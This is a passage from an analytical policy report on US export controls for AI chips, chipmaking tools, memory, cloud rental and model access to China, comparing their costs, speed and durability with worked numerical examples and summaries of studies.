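In practice the gain within China would probably be smaller. OpenAI and Anthropic do not officially offer their models there, so Chinese developers already have much of this protection, and a new ban would mainly affect customers who use intermediaries or foreign subsidiaries. Competition from free open-weight models also makes it hard for any Chinese lab to charge 20 percent more.

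A worldwide withdrawal like the one in June is meant to keep a model away from adversaries, but it also helps Chinese developers in their export markets, where Chinese policy cannot protect them from American competition. If the best American models disappear from Brazil or Indonesia, a Chinese lab can raise its prices there or win more customers at its current prices.

Higher revenue can help one Chinese lab outbid another for scarce accelerators, but it does not replace the accelerators lost, so the labs together cannot train more than before.

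### What Chinese labs learn from American models

Access to American models also helps rivals, and closing it removes that help. Chinese engineers can use the models to write code and run experiments. They can also distil them, using a strong "teacher" model's answers to train their own "student" model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query. The Chinese lab can keep and reuse an answer that the American lab's accelerators had to compute only once.

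AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries the results of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and government records on using US models to train Chinese ones. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with a smaller OpenAI model and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models further. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to teach a smaller model how to divide programming work among several AI agents.

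These cases show that distillation is common in China, but they are weaker evidence about the frontier. The researchers were adding particular skills to existing models, often small ones. Beijing encourages distillation largely because it wants cheap models for its factories. The Shanghai team itself warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Distillation also cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and training the student model still takes a lot of computing power.

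People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason they had caught up as far as they had. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because it affects how much credit Chinese developers get for their progress.

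Distillation's share of a rival's pace has a large effect on how long a lead lasts. A leader that is eight months ahead can work at half speed for 16 months before a rival at full speed catches up. If distillation accounts for a tenth of the rival's pace, stopping it extends this to 8 / (0.9 − 0.5) = 20 months. If it accounts for a quarter, stopping it extends this to 32 months.

The best evidence so far comes from late 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had made distillation harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Zhipu (Z.AI) missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation and said that the new limits on rented computing could push the release into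 2027. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of that size. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to grow to 12 or more if it loses all its foreign computing.

This suggests that the safeguards work to some extent, but the evidence is one anonymous account of one model, and large training runs often finish late for other reasons. Moonshot's forecast covers only computing. The two restrictions came so close together that even a clear slowdown in 2027 would not show which one caused it.

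Developers try to prevent distillation by looking for accounts that ask huge numbers of systematic questions, and by hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning, which makes particularly good training material. Small projects are hard to catch because an ordinary business customer could collect 5,000 answers, as the Shanghai team did, without attracting attention. A lab that wants millions of answers has to spread its questions over many accounts, which costs more and leaves more traces.

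The safeguards also depend on what other developers do. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot began to distil models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. A Chinese lab needs only one good model to distil from, so the American lab with the weakest safeguards largely determines how much protection the others get. The government could require all of them to meet the same standard, but it has instead raised the issue with Beijing. In July 2026, American officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some of this activity might be intellectual property theft. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and made no firm commitments.

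An access ban can raise a developer's revenue, but it also raises its costs if the developer had been distilling American models. In the running example, the developer gained 20 in revenue when American models left the market. If it had trained on their answers and must now spend 10 percent more on computing to replace them, its costs rise from 78 to 85.8 and its effective rate falls from +5 to −14.5 percent. If it needs over a quarter more computing, it is worse off than when its customers could use American models. An access ban therefore hurts the labs that distil most but helps those that distil least, which are probably the ones the leading state should worry about in the long run.

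Safeguards aimed only at distillation avoid this problem. They keep the training data from Chinese labs but still let ordinary customers choose American models, so Chinese developers cannot raise their prices.

### Open-weight substitutes

An access ban has little effect once people can download a model with the same abilities. Two weeks after Fable 5 returned, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by the end of July. In British and American tests of its hacking abilities, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a set of software flaws, against 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. It completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help from them than these results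 suggest. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The gap is still large enough that a ban on the best American models would deny attackers something useful. But if open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four months on average, as Epoch AI found for 2026, a ban on any one model loses most of its value within the year, though perhaps more slowly for hacking than for other tasks. To keep a rival behind, the government would have to restrict each new generation, and American labs could never sell their best models abroad.

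Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. The usual precedent is encryption, which the United States restricted as a munition in the 1990s. Programmers abroad wrote their own versions, the software spread at almost no cost, and the government had dropped most of the controls by 2000. The comparison is only partly fair, because a few good programmers can write encryption software, while a frontier model requires thousands of accelerators, which the United States can still limit. A government that wants time for safety work also does not need to stop the spread, since a delay of eight months might be enough. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the weakness of chip controls. It predicts that rivals will get around any single control and recommends limiting both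 computing and access to models.

Open weights also let other countries avoid depending on Washington. DeepSeek has published the weights of V4 Pro, and Tao reports that open-source software now runs the model on several Huawei systems. A government that adopts both the model and the Huawei hardware can ignore American controls on chips and models. But it would still depend on China for the next version. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future releases, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Users could keep the weights they had already downloaded, but these would soon fall behind newer models.

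### Protecting weights from theft

A ban on exporting weights does not prevent theft, so the Diffusion Rule also set security standards for companies that wanted to run large data centres abroad. CSIS counts 19 requirements, from vetting staff to destroying old hardware safely. The strictest, which covered weights, required operators to limit how fast data could leave the system and to allow contact with the model only through narrow interfaces. Operators also had to meet the US government's FedRAMP High standard for sensitive data, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

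A limit on outgoing data works well because a model's weights are far larger than the answers it sends to users. A billion tokens of text take up roughly 4 gigabytes, so a data centre limited to 10 gigabytes a day could still send out about 2.5 billion tokens of answers daily. A thief using the same connection would need 280 days to remove a 2.8-terabyte model. The limit does not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive, so a lab also needs to encrypt them and restrict the number of people who can access them.

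Each additional copy of a model's weights raises the risk of a leak. If a lab keeps its weights at 20 sites and each has a 1 percent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18 percent. Labs that serve customers around the world want many sites near those customers, so limiting the number of copies hurts sales. Security restrictions can also hinder research. Rozenshtein warns that barring foreign employees from the weights would shut out some of the people needed to fix a model's flaws and, in the long run, make it harder for American labs to hire abroad.

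The standards lapsed along with the rule, so American labs now largely decide for themselves how well to guard their weights. A lab will probably spend too little on security, because it pays the whole cost but would bear only part of the harm from a leak. A leak to China would also wipe out much of the lead that other American labs have built, and with it any time the country might have used for safety work.

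## What controls cost the firms and states that impose them

Controls on tools, memory, accelerators and models all take customers away from companies in the leading state and its allies. Opponents argue that this can eventually shrink the lead the government wants to preserve, because sales to China help pay for the research that maintains it.

### From lost sales to lost research

Designing a new chip costs billions of dollars, while each additional copy costs little. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) bases its argument on this difference. Suppose a company has chip sales of 100, spends 40 on production, 20 on research and 10 on other overheads, and keeps 30 as profit. If a control cuts its sales by a fifth, revenue falls to 80 and production costs fall to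 32, but research and overheads still cost 30, so profit falls by 40 percent, to 18.

The company could restore its profit by cutting research from 20 to 8, or cut research in line with sales, to 16. It could also keep research at 20 and accept the lower profit, which may be the safest choice if its competitors are spending heavily. The arithmetic explains why chipmakers dislike controls, but not how controls affect research.

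Lost customers may also become competitors. ITIF cites a forecast that Qualcomm, an American maker of phone processors, would lose $11.8 billion in sales in 2024 because export controls had led Huawei to produce its own processors. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* accepts that the controls held China back at first, but suggests that within a few years the cost to American industry may harm US security more than the controls help it. CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures* cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the United States tightened controls on machine tools and, according to CEPA, drove American toolmakers out of business. Those companies were also losing customers at home to Japanese competitors, which weakens the precedent.

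### What happened to American suppliers

The most careful study of suppliers, *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), covers many industries. It uses a database of business relationships to find the American suppliers of 732 Chinese companies and institutions that the US government had put on its restricted lists. It compares these suppliers with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, but not to anyone on the lists. The comparison runs from three years before a customer's listing to three years after.

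The suppliers did more than the law required. They became 50 to 75 percent more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers who were not on any list, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. They may have feared that these customers would pass goods on to listed companies or be listed themselves. Over the three years, they did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for the loss.

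The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their workforce by 6.6 percent, relative to the comparison firms. Their operating profit fell by a quarter of its average level. Banks lent them less and charged them more. In the 20 days after a listing, a supplier's shares lost about 2.5 percent more than market movements would explain. This loss was $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156 suppliers in the stock market sample. The $130 billion is a one-off fall in value that reflects expected profits over many years, not an annual loss.

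Suppliers' capital spending did not fall significantly. Crosignani and colleagues take this as a sign that the suppliers' long-term prospects had changed little, and that they adjusted mainly by cutting jobs. The study confirms the first half of the opponents' argument, that controls cost suppliers a good deal of revenue, but cannot settle the second half because it did not measure research spending.

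*CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau paper by Basker and Kamal (2026), found that losses from export controls can spread to a firm's other business. After the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014, the affected American firms also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. Finding any such effects is notable because Russia is a much smaller market for American technology than China.

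### Who took over the sales

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studies trade instead of companies. It uses monthly exports of 32 types of semiconductor product from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024, a period that includes four rounds of American controls. For each round, it compares the change in exports of the controlled products to China with the change in exports of the same products to other countries and the change in exports of uncontrolled semiconductor products to China. These comparisons remove changes that affected a product everywhere or all trade with China.

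| Exports to China | Estimated effect of US controls |
|---|---|
| Chips from the United States | −21.6% |
| Chipmaking tools from the United States | no significant change |
| Chipmaking tools from the other six economies | +66% |
| of which the European Union | +139% |
| of which Japan | +65% |
| of which Taiwan | −38% |

The extra tool sales were worth about $11.5 billion a year. American toolmakers lost market share to European and Japanese competitors, even though American tool exports did not fall. Bonnet and colleagues express the results as taxes by dividing the change in exports by an assumed trade elasticity of five. By this measure, the controls acted like a 4 percent export tax on American chips and a 13 percent subsidy for foreign tools.

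These tax figures are far smaller than the implied tariffs of 80 percent and more on smuggled Nvidia servers, partly because each customs code covers many ordinary chips that remained legal to sell. The method also can't produce large figures, because with an elasticity of five even a complete ban would count as a tax of only 20 percent. The figures are useful for comparing whole product groups, but not for measuring how strongly a control affects its actual target.

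The 21.6 percent figure probably misses most of Nvidia's lost sales, because American customs data count goods that leave the United States and TSMC makes Nvidia's accelerators in Taiwan. The figure is also only weakly statistically significant. The increase in tool exports is better established, but its size is uncertain. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of products, the estimate fell from 66 to about 37 percent. Some of the buying was also stockpiling by Chinese chipmakers that expected Dutch and Japanese controls, and toolmakers won't make those sales later.

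### Did research budgets fall?

*Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a 2024 CSIS study by Andreas Schumacher, examined research spending among the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock index of leading American and allied chip firms. Schumacher used transcripts of their investor calls to identify the firms affected by the 2019 listing of Huawei or the October 2022 controls, then compared those firms' research spending in the two years before and after each measure.

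After the 2019 Huawei listing, research spending rose by about 30 percent at both affected and unaffected firms. Patent applications rose by 21 percent at affected firms and 12 percent at unaffected firms. After the 2022 controls, affected firms raised research spending by 68 percent and unaffected firms by 27 percent. Schumacher found no case in which managers told investors that the Huawei listing had reduced innovation.

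The study shows that a company can lose much of a large market and still increase its research, provided that demand elsewhere grows fast enough. This does not mean that controls encourage research. The 2022 controls applied to the chips and tools behind the AI boom, so they affected firms whose sales were about to take off. The study gives this as one possible explanation, along with government subsidies, continued close work with leading customers, and market shares large enough to absorb a loss. Nobody can observe how much Nvidia would have spent on research if it had also kept the Chinese market. A good test would need a similar company that the controls did not affect, but the 2022 rule applied to every American company with a comparable chip.

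### The estimate of a 24 percent loss

The most quoted forecast of lost research spending comes from ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (November 2025), which models American chip companies losing all their sales in China. In 2024 those companies sold $318 billion of chips, including $77 billion in China, and spent 17.7 percent of revenue, or about $56 billion, on research. If that percentage stayed the same, as ITIF assumes, losing the Chinese sales would cut research spending by about $14 billion, or 24 percent.

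The research percentage cancels out of this calculation. China accounts for 24 percent of sales, and if research always moves in line with sales, losing China must cost 24 percent of research. The result would be the same if the companies spent 5 percent of revenue on research or 30 percent. A more general version is

research lost = s × b × (1 − d) × e,

where s is China's share of sales, b is the fraction of Chinese sales that the controls stop, d is the fraction of those sales that other customers replace, and e is the percentage by which companies cut research when sales fall by 1 percent. ITIF sets d to zero and e to one, and varies b.

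| Case | b | d | Research lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, full decoupling | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| ITIF, half of Chinese sales | 50% | 0% | 12% |
| ITIF, a quarter of Chinese sales | 25% | 0% | 6% |
| ITIF, restrictions on listed companies only | 10% | 0% | 2.4% |
| A quarter of Chinese sales, half replaced | 25% | 50% | 3% |

Full decoupling would include the simple chips in cars and washing machines, which no American control on AI covers. ITIF acknowledges that the scenario is hypothetical. It calls the assumption that research stays a constant percentage of sales conservative, because companies usually cut research by a larger percentage than their sales fall (an e above one). Experience since 2022 suggests the opposite, at least during a boom.

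d depends on the state of the market, and in 2026 it was high for accelerators. The US government required that H200 exports not delay American orders, which makes sense only if chips are scarce. Even the full American cap of about 900,000 H200s would have equalled only about 4 percent of the computing power Nvidia produced that year. Memory makers could also sell to someone else whatever they could not sell to China. But demand is limited. Rents for Blackwell chips were falling by late November, and Chinese companies had ordered weaker Nvidia cards with a list price of over $35 billion, so Nvidia could still lose a lot if all trade with China stopped.

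Toolmakers are less able to replace lost Chinese sales. Memory companies with operating margins above 70 percent have good reason to order more machines, which should make up for some of the loss. But TSMC has a use for the DUV machines that SMIC cannot buy only if it is adding that kind of capacity, and most of its investment goes into finer generations. Toolmakers also cannot replace the income from servicing machines in China by finding other customers. ASML makes about a fifth of its sales in China, so by ITIF's method it could lose up to a fifth of its research budget, though a ban on DUV sales and servicing would not stop all of its business there.

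The controls in force in 2026 have therefore probably reduced research spending across the American chip industry by a few percent at most. The loss could grow quickly in a slump, when d falls towards zero and companies have less cash to maintain research spending.

ITIF's model also leaves out the effect that worries opponents most, which is that less research should lead to worse chips and worse chips to lower sales, so that the damage builds up over time. In the model, lost sales in China grow at their past rate, and the shortfall in research shrinks from 24 percent to 21 percent after five years and 17 percent after ten, because sales elsewhere grow faster. The model assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule. It assigns the lost sales to other countries' firms in proportion to their present market shares, so South Korean companies gain $21 billion and Chinese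 ones only $9 billion. If the ban also applied to South Korean companies, Chinese makers could gain much more.

### When crippling a foreign industry pays

A control can also benefit the leading state economically if production moves there. In *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024) ask when a country becomes richer through sabotage, their term for making foreign producers less productive. Their basic model has two countries, Home and Foreign, and many goods. Labour is the only input, and whichever country can make a good more cheaply supplies it to both.

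Suppose Foreign makes a good for 100 and Home could make it for 120, so Home imports it. If Home's government raises Foreign's cost to 110, Home still imports the good but pays more. If Foreign can no longer make it, Home's firms make it for 120. Buyers pay even more, but Home's firms now need extra workers to supply both countries. Home's wages rise relative to Foreign's, so Home's workers can afford more of everything they still import, which economists call an improvement in the terms of trade.

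The change in Home's real income from eliminating Foreign's production is roughly

share × [1 / ((1 + θ)(1 − m)) − ln h],

where share is the good's share of spending, m is the share of all Home's spending that goes on imports, and h is Home's cost divided by Foreign's. The trade elasticity, θ, measures how strongly trade responds to costs. The first term in the brackets is the gain from higher relative wages, and ln h is the loss from producing less efficiently. For two equal countries that each import half of what they buy, with θ = 4, the first term is 0.4. The table applies this to a good that makes up 1 percent of spending.

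| Foreign's cost | Producer | Change in Home's real income |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Foreign | +0.11% |
| 100 (no intervention) | Foreign | 0 |
| 110 | Foreign | −0.10% |
| 119 | Foreign | −0.17% |
| Foreign cannot produce | Home | +0.22% |

The worst policy is one that almost prices Foreign out of the market. Home then pays nearly as much as if it made the good itself, but gets none of the extra work. Helping Foreign become more productive also makes Home richer, because imports get cheaper. If Home's cost were 160 instead of 120, eliminating Foreign's production would lower Home's income by 0.07 percent, so sabotage raises Home's income only where Home is nearly as efficient as Foreign.

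To model real industries, Liu and colleagues add transport costs and treat domestic and foreign products as imperfect substitutes, which smooths out the sudden jump. Moving 1 percent of American spending from foreign to domestic electronics would raise real income by 0.56 percent if the elasticity θ is 2 and by 0.21 percent if it is 4. The United States imports 57 percent of the semiconductors it uses. Partial sabotage of foreign semiconductor production would lower American income, but eliminating that production would raise it. If θ is 4, eliminating it would raise American income by less than slightly improving foreign productivity would.

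Under their formula, losing all foreign chips would raise the effective price of chips in the United States by about 46 percent. Since chips make up 0.5 percent of consumption, this would reduce real income by about 0.19 percent. The country would gain overall only if higher relative wages outweighed that loss.

"Foreign" in this calculation means every other country, so eliminating foreign production would mean closing TSMC's plants in Taiwan and Samsung's in South Korea, which no American government wants. Controls on China alone, however strict, remove only part of the foreign supply, and much of the lost production would move to Taiwan or South Korea instead of the United States. Such controls may therefore fall in the range where American income goes down. The model also fits accelerators poorly, because the United States doesn't import Huawei's chips. American companies sell accelerators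 to China and lose those sales under a ban.

Liu and colleagues assume that sabotage costs nothing to carry out, so they leave out the lost revenue that Crosignani and colleagues measured. They also leave out learning, which would add to Home's gain in later years if its own firms took over the orders, but would help China if Chinese manufacturers did. They leave out retaliation too. In 2023 Beijing banned products of the American memory maker Micron from critical infrastructure, and Micron now plans to stop supplying server chips to China. China's postponed rule on rare earth magnets could do more damage. A model in which the Foreign government responds would probably show smaller gains from sabotage, and might show none.

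### National income and relative position

A government that wants time for safety work may accept a lower income for a longer lead. Suppose both countries normally make 12 months of progress a year. A control that slows the leader to 11.6 months and the rival to 10 adds 1.6 months to the lead every year, even if it makes both countries poorer. If the rival finds other suppliers and slows only to 11.8, the same control shortens the lead by 0.2 months a year.

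In a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, one of Crosignani's co-authors, CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* concedes that controls reduce American profits but argues that firms' relative competitive position matters more. It sees a greater danger that foreign competitors will supply China anyway, and that Chinese firms will catch up and later displace American products.

Something like this seems to have happened with tools up to 2024. European and Japanese toolmakers gained market share, and China's total imports of tools grew. Customs data don't show whether those imports included the best machines, so the controls may still have slowed China's most advanced plants. But where allies can supply an equivalent machine, American firms lose sales under a purely American ban, and China hardly slows. If the allies join, their companies lose sales too, but the ban has a much better chance of lengthening the lead.

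Selling also narrows the lead. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that American sales before 2018 earned revenue for US firms but also helped China develop competitive capabilities. Ending the sales does not necessarily stop that development. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a 2007 US rule on goods that the Chinese military could use. The government had planned to control 77 types of product but dropped 18 after a review, so the researchers could compare Chinese importers of the controlled products with importers of the dropped ones.

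Firms that had imported the controlled products raised research spending by 49 percent and applied for 41 percent more patents than other firms. Related patent applications by their Chinese suppliers of such products more than quadrupled. This is good evidence that controls make the restricted state try harder, but weaker evidence that they help it catch up, because a firm that has to reinvent something it used to buy may spend more on research and still be further behind. The importers did not fully replace what they had lost, since their total foreign purchases of controlled goods fell by 55 percent.

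The leading state can also offset some of its own firms' losses. Replacing all the research lost in ITIF's worst case would cost about $14 billion a year, which the US government could afford, having authorised $280 billion for domestic science and chipmaking in 2022. Branstetter (2024), in *Export controls and U.S.-China technology competition in an interdependent world*, argues that the largest barrier to progress at leading American chip and technology firms is a shortage of trained engineers. If so, firms would spend part of any extra revenue from China on higher salaries for the same people, and losing that revenue would reduce research by less than the dollar figures suggest. Branstetter proposes up to 500,000 skilled-worker visas a year for at least five years, which would lengthen the lead by speeding up American progress, without reducing American firms' foreign sales.

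## Comparing the layers by effect, speed and durability

The table compares one control at each layer of the supply chain. The fourth column gives the running example's results as percentage changes in Chinese firms' value added per unit.

| Layer and control | Who bears the cost | Who gains | Running example | How soon it acts | How long it lasts | Whose cooperation it needs | How buyers get around it |
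|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: proposed limits on DUV sales and servicing | Huawei, CXMT, ASML, Tokyo Electron | Chinese toolmakers | Accelerator maker −25% | 3 to 5 years, less if machines fail without service | Until about 2030 for DUV, longer for EUV | Netherlands, Japan | Stockpiles, spare parts, remote repairs |
| Memory: HBM ban | Huawei and its customers | CXMT | Accelerator maker −100% | 1 to 2 years, once stocks run out | Weakens from about 2028 | South Korea | Stockpiles, HBM in partly assembled modules |
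| Accelerators: ban on Nvidia's best chips | Chinese cloud firms and labs, Nvidia | Huawei, smugglers | Accelerator maker +125%, cloud firm −75% | Months | Until Huawei can replace Nvidia, probably after 2030 | Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia | Smuggling, rental abroad |
| Cloud: licences for large rentals | Chinese labs, Southeast Asian data centres | Chinese cloud firms, Huawei | Model developer from 0 to −45%, cloud firm from −75% to 0 | Months | As long as the accelerator ban | Malaysia, Singapore, Japan | Front companies, small rentals, data centres in the United States |
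| Models: ban on foreign access | US labs, their foreign customers, Chinese labs that distil | Chinese labs that do not distil | Model developer from −45% to +5% | Hours | Less than a year for each model | None for access, every host country for weights | Resellers, open-weight models, theft |

Controls late in the chain generally take effect sooner than controls on chipmaking tools, but one of them, a ban on model access, also wears off soonest. The accelerator ban acts within months and could still matter after 2030, but it helps Huawei more than any other control does.

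Tool controls also take longer to come into force. The Commerce Department needed only one letter to make Anthropic withdraw two models. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was still mapping how Chinese firms rented chips abroad, and the rule on rentals followed three months later. Congress has had the MATCH Act since April 2026. If it passes the bill in January 2027 and allies take the full 150 days to align, sales of DUV machines will stop around June. In the simple model of Chinese fabs, a sales ban starting then would not reduce the number of accelerators in use by a third until mid-2032, months after the act had expired. The Commerce Department could keep the restrictions under its own authority, but a later administration might not want to.

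Chinese fabs can use such delays to stockpile. Tech Policy Press notes that Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled from 2022 to 2023 and doubled again the next year. Checking what happens to the machines after they are sold is difficult because inspectors need permission from the Chinese authorities, which can take weeks.

Cloud access matters in more countries than the five where the November rule requires a licence for nearly every shipment. The Carnegie Endowment reports that in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s. The deal far exceeds the new limit, which applies in every foreign country, but American officials would probably need Japanese help to find out who uses such a site.

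### Which rankings survive different assumptions

Two numbers in the running example are especially doubtful. Memory probably makes up closer to 10 percent of an accelerator's price than 40, and licensed Nvidia sales could limit the rise in Chinese accelerator prices to 20 percent instead of 50. The table shows how the results change.

| Firm and control | Original figures | Memory is 10% of the price | Accelerators rise by 20% | Both changes |
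|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator maker, tools restricted | −25% | −14% | −25% | −14% |
| Accelerator maker, memory restricted | −100% | −14% | −100% | −14% |
| Accelerator maker, foreign accelerators restricted | +125% | +71% | +50% | +29% |
| Accelerator maker, all three restricted | 0% | +43% | −75% | 0% |
| Cloud firm, foreign rental open | −75% | −75% | −30% | −30% |
| Model developer, foreign rental closed | −45% | −45% | −18% | −18% |

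Each control taken alone helps or hurts the same firms in every column. The ranking of the two input controls is less certain. In the original example, the memory control appears to hurt Huawei four times as much as the tool control, but the two hurt it equally if memory is a small part of the cost. If Huawei has to pay several times the normal price for smuggled HBM, the memory control again hurts it more.

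The combined effect on Huawei is the least certain result, ranging from −75 to +43 percent, so it is unclear from these figures whether American policy as a whole has made Huawei's accelerator business more or less profitable. Huawei's customers pay more in every case, which is the more useful finding for a government that cares more about Chinese models than about Huawei's profits. Cloud firms bear the cost if developers can rent abroad, and developers bear it if they can't.

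### Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2027 and 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates the compute gap under two American policies. In the first, President Trump takes a transactional approach to Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American computing power through large US cloud firms. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200s. Rhodium compares all that is installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

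The table adds Chinese computing as a percentage of the US total, which is one divided by the gap.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, Chinese chip output grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed rental through US cloud firms | 7x (14%) | 5x (20%) | 3x (33%) |
| Strict enforcement | 12x (8%) | 17x (6%) | 5x (20%) |

Strict enforcement doubles the gap from 6x to 12x in 2027. Compared with licensed rental, it leaves Chinese firms with about 40% less computing power that year, assuming the US total is the same in both scenarios. Rental probably accounts for much of the difference. Before the November rule, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported a forecast that China's rented capacity would grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei's entire 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000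 H100s.

By 2030, Chinese chip production matters as much as American policy on rental and sales. Strict enforcement lowers China's percentage by about 14 points if Chinese output grows slowly and by about 13 if it grows fast. Fast growth raises the percentage by about the same amount under either policy. These differences come from rounded ratios, so their near equality may be partly coincidental.

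A leading state that wants to slow down in 2027 or 2028 therefore has to rely mainly on controls on accelerators and rental. Restricting tools and memory would do less by then, but it would make slow growth in Chinese chip output more likely in 2030. These restrictions have to begin years before they take effect, so a government that waits until 2029 to see how well Huawei is doing will be too late for tool controls to affect the gap in 2030.

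The national ratio of computing power can also differ from the ratio between individual labs. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* judges export controls partly by the number of chips a country can devote to a single frontier model. Suppose the national gap is 5x, China gives half its computing power to one lab, and the United States divides all of its computing power equally among four. Each American lab has only 2.5 times as much as the Chinese lab. If the national gap is 12x, each American lab has six times as much. A concentrated Chinese effort would make strict enforcement more valuable, though it would leave other Chinese companies very short of computing power.

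Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome lies between the two scenarios, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its technology advisers keep gaining and losing influence. Beijing would keep pursuing self-reliance. Huawei could then retain much of the protection it gets from both governments' restrictions, while Chinese labs would still get some foreign computing through any channels still open.

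### Controls that reinforce or offset each other

The accelerator ban and the rental control reinforce each other, because a Chinese lab that can rent B300s in Malaysia has little need to buy them. But closing the rental route makes smuggling more profitable by raising the price of computing in China. Rhodium Group considers closing both routes a precondition for either of its scenarios.

The smuggling route seems to be large. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, equivalent to about half of the data-centre capacity under construction in Malaysia in early 2025. Part of their evidence comes from customs records, in which China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. The figures differ because Chinese officials record where goods were made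 and Taiwanese officials record where they go first, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The records also include ordinary servers that China can buy legally, but servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips.

American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* says that officials have no effective way to track AI chips at scale. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills planned for the defence package, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. According to Faisal, Nvidia has announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. Tracking supports both the accelerator ban and the rental control, because a regulator that knows where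 the chips are can ask who uses them.

The effects of restricting tools and memory overlap at any given moment, because Huawei needs both a processor and memory for each accelerator. Suppose it has enough processors for two million accelerators but enough memory for only one million. A tool control that cuts processor supply by 30 percent leaves output at one million. If CXMT later makes enough memory for two million, the same control limits output to 1.4 million. The tool control serves as a backup for the memory ban. It also prolongs the ban's effect by making it harder for CXMT to expand.

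Licensed H200 sales undo part of the memory ban. Each H200 contains 141 gigabytes of HBM, so 900,000 of them, roughly the American cap, would bring about 127 million gigabytes into China. That is three quarters of what Epoch AI estimates Huawei received for its entire stockpile. The 200,000 H200s that Beijing reportedly planned to admit would bring in 28 million gigabytes. Huawei can't easily use this memory in its own accelerators, but Chinese labs still benefit from it. On the other hand, H200 sales take orders away from Huawei, while tool and memory controls do not.

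At the model layer, safeguards against distillation reinforce the other controls. A ban on ordinary access to models partly offsets those controls, because it lets Chinese developers raise their prices.

### How Chinese retaliation changes the ranking

Rhodium Group rates China as dominant in critical raw materials, a stage that comes before all five layers, while the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors and cloud services. According to *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a briefing on rare earths, China has about 60 percent of the world's rare-earth mining, more than 90 percent of refining and close to 90 percent of finished permanent magnets. Some of these metals let magnets withstand heat, so they are used in electric cars, guided weapons and data-centre equipment. Most have no commercial substitute.

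In February 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that Beijing was choosing niche metals that would hurt strategic industries without disturbing world markets much. It expected more restrictions, probably including rare earths, each more damaging than the last. Two months later China restricted several rare earths, and in October it announced wider controls, which it then suspended under the trade truce. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, says the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. Under the American rental rule, data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February to get a licence, so Beijing can respond to the rule before that deadline.

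Beijing can also choose smaller targets. In June 2026 it restricted exports to ten American companies, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials, after the Pentagon blacklisted Chinese companies. *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response* (Kok, 2026) presents this as a measured reply while relations were improving.

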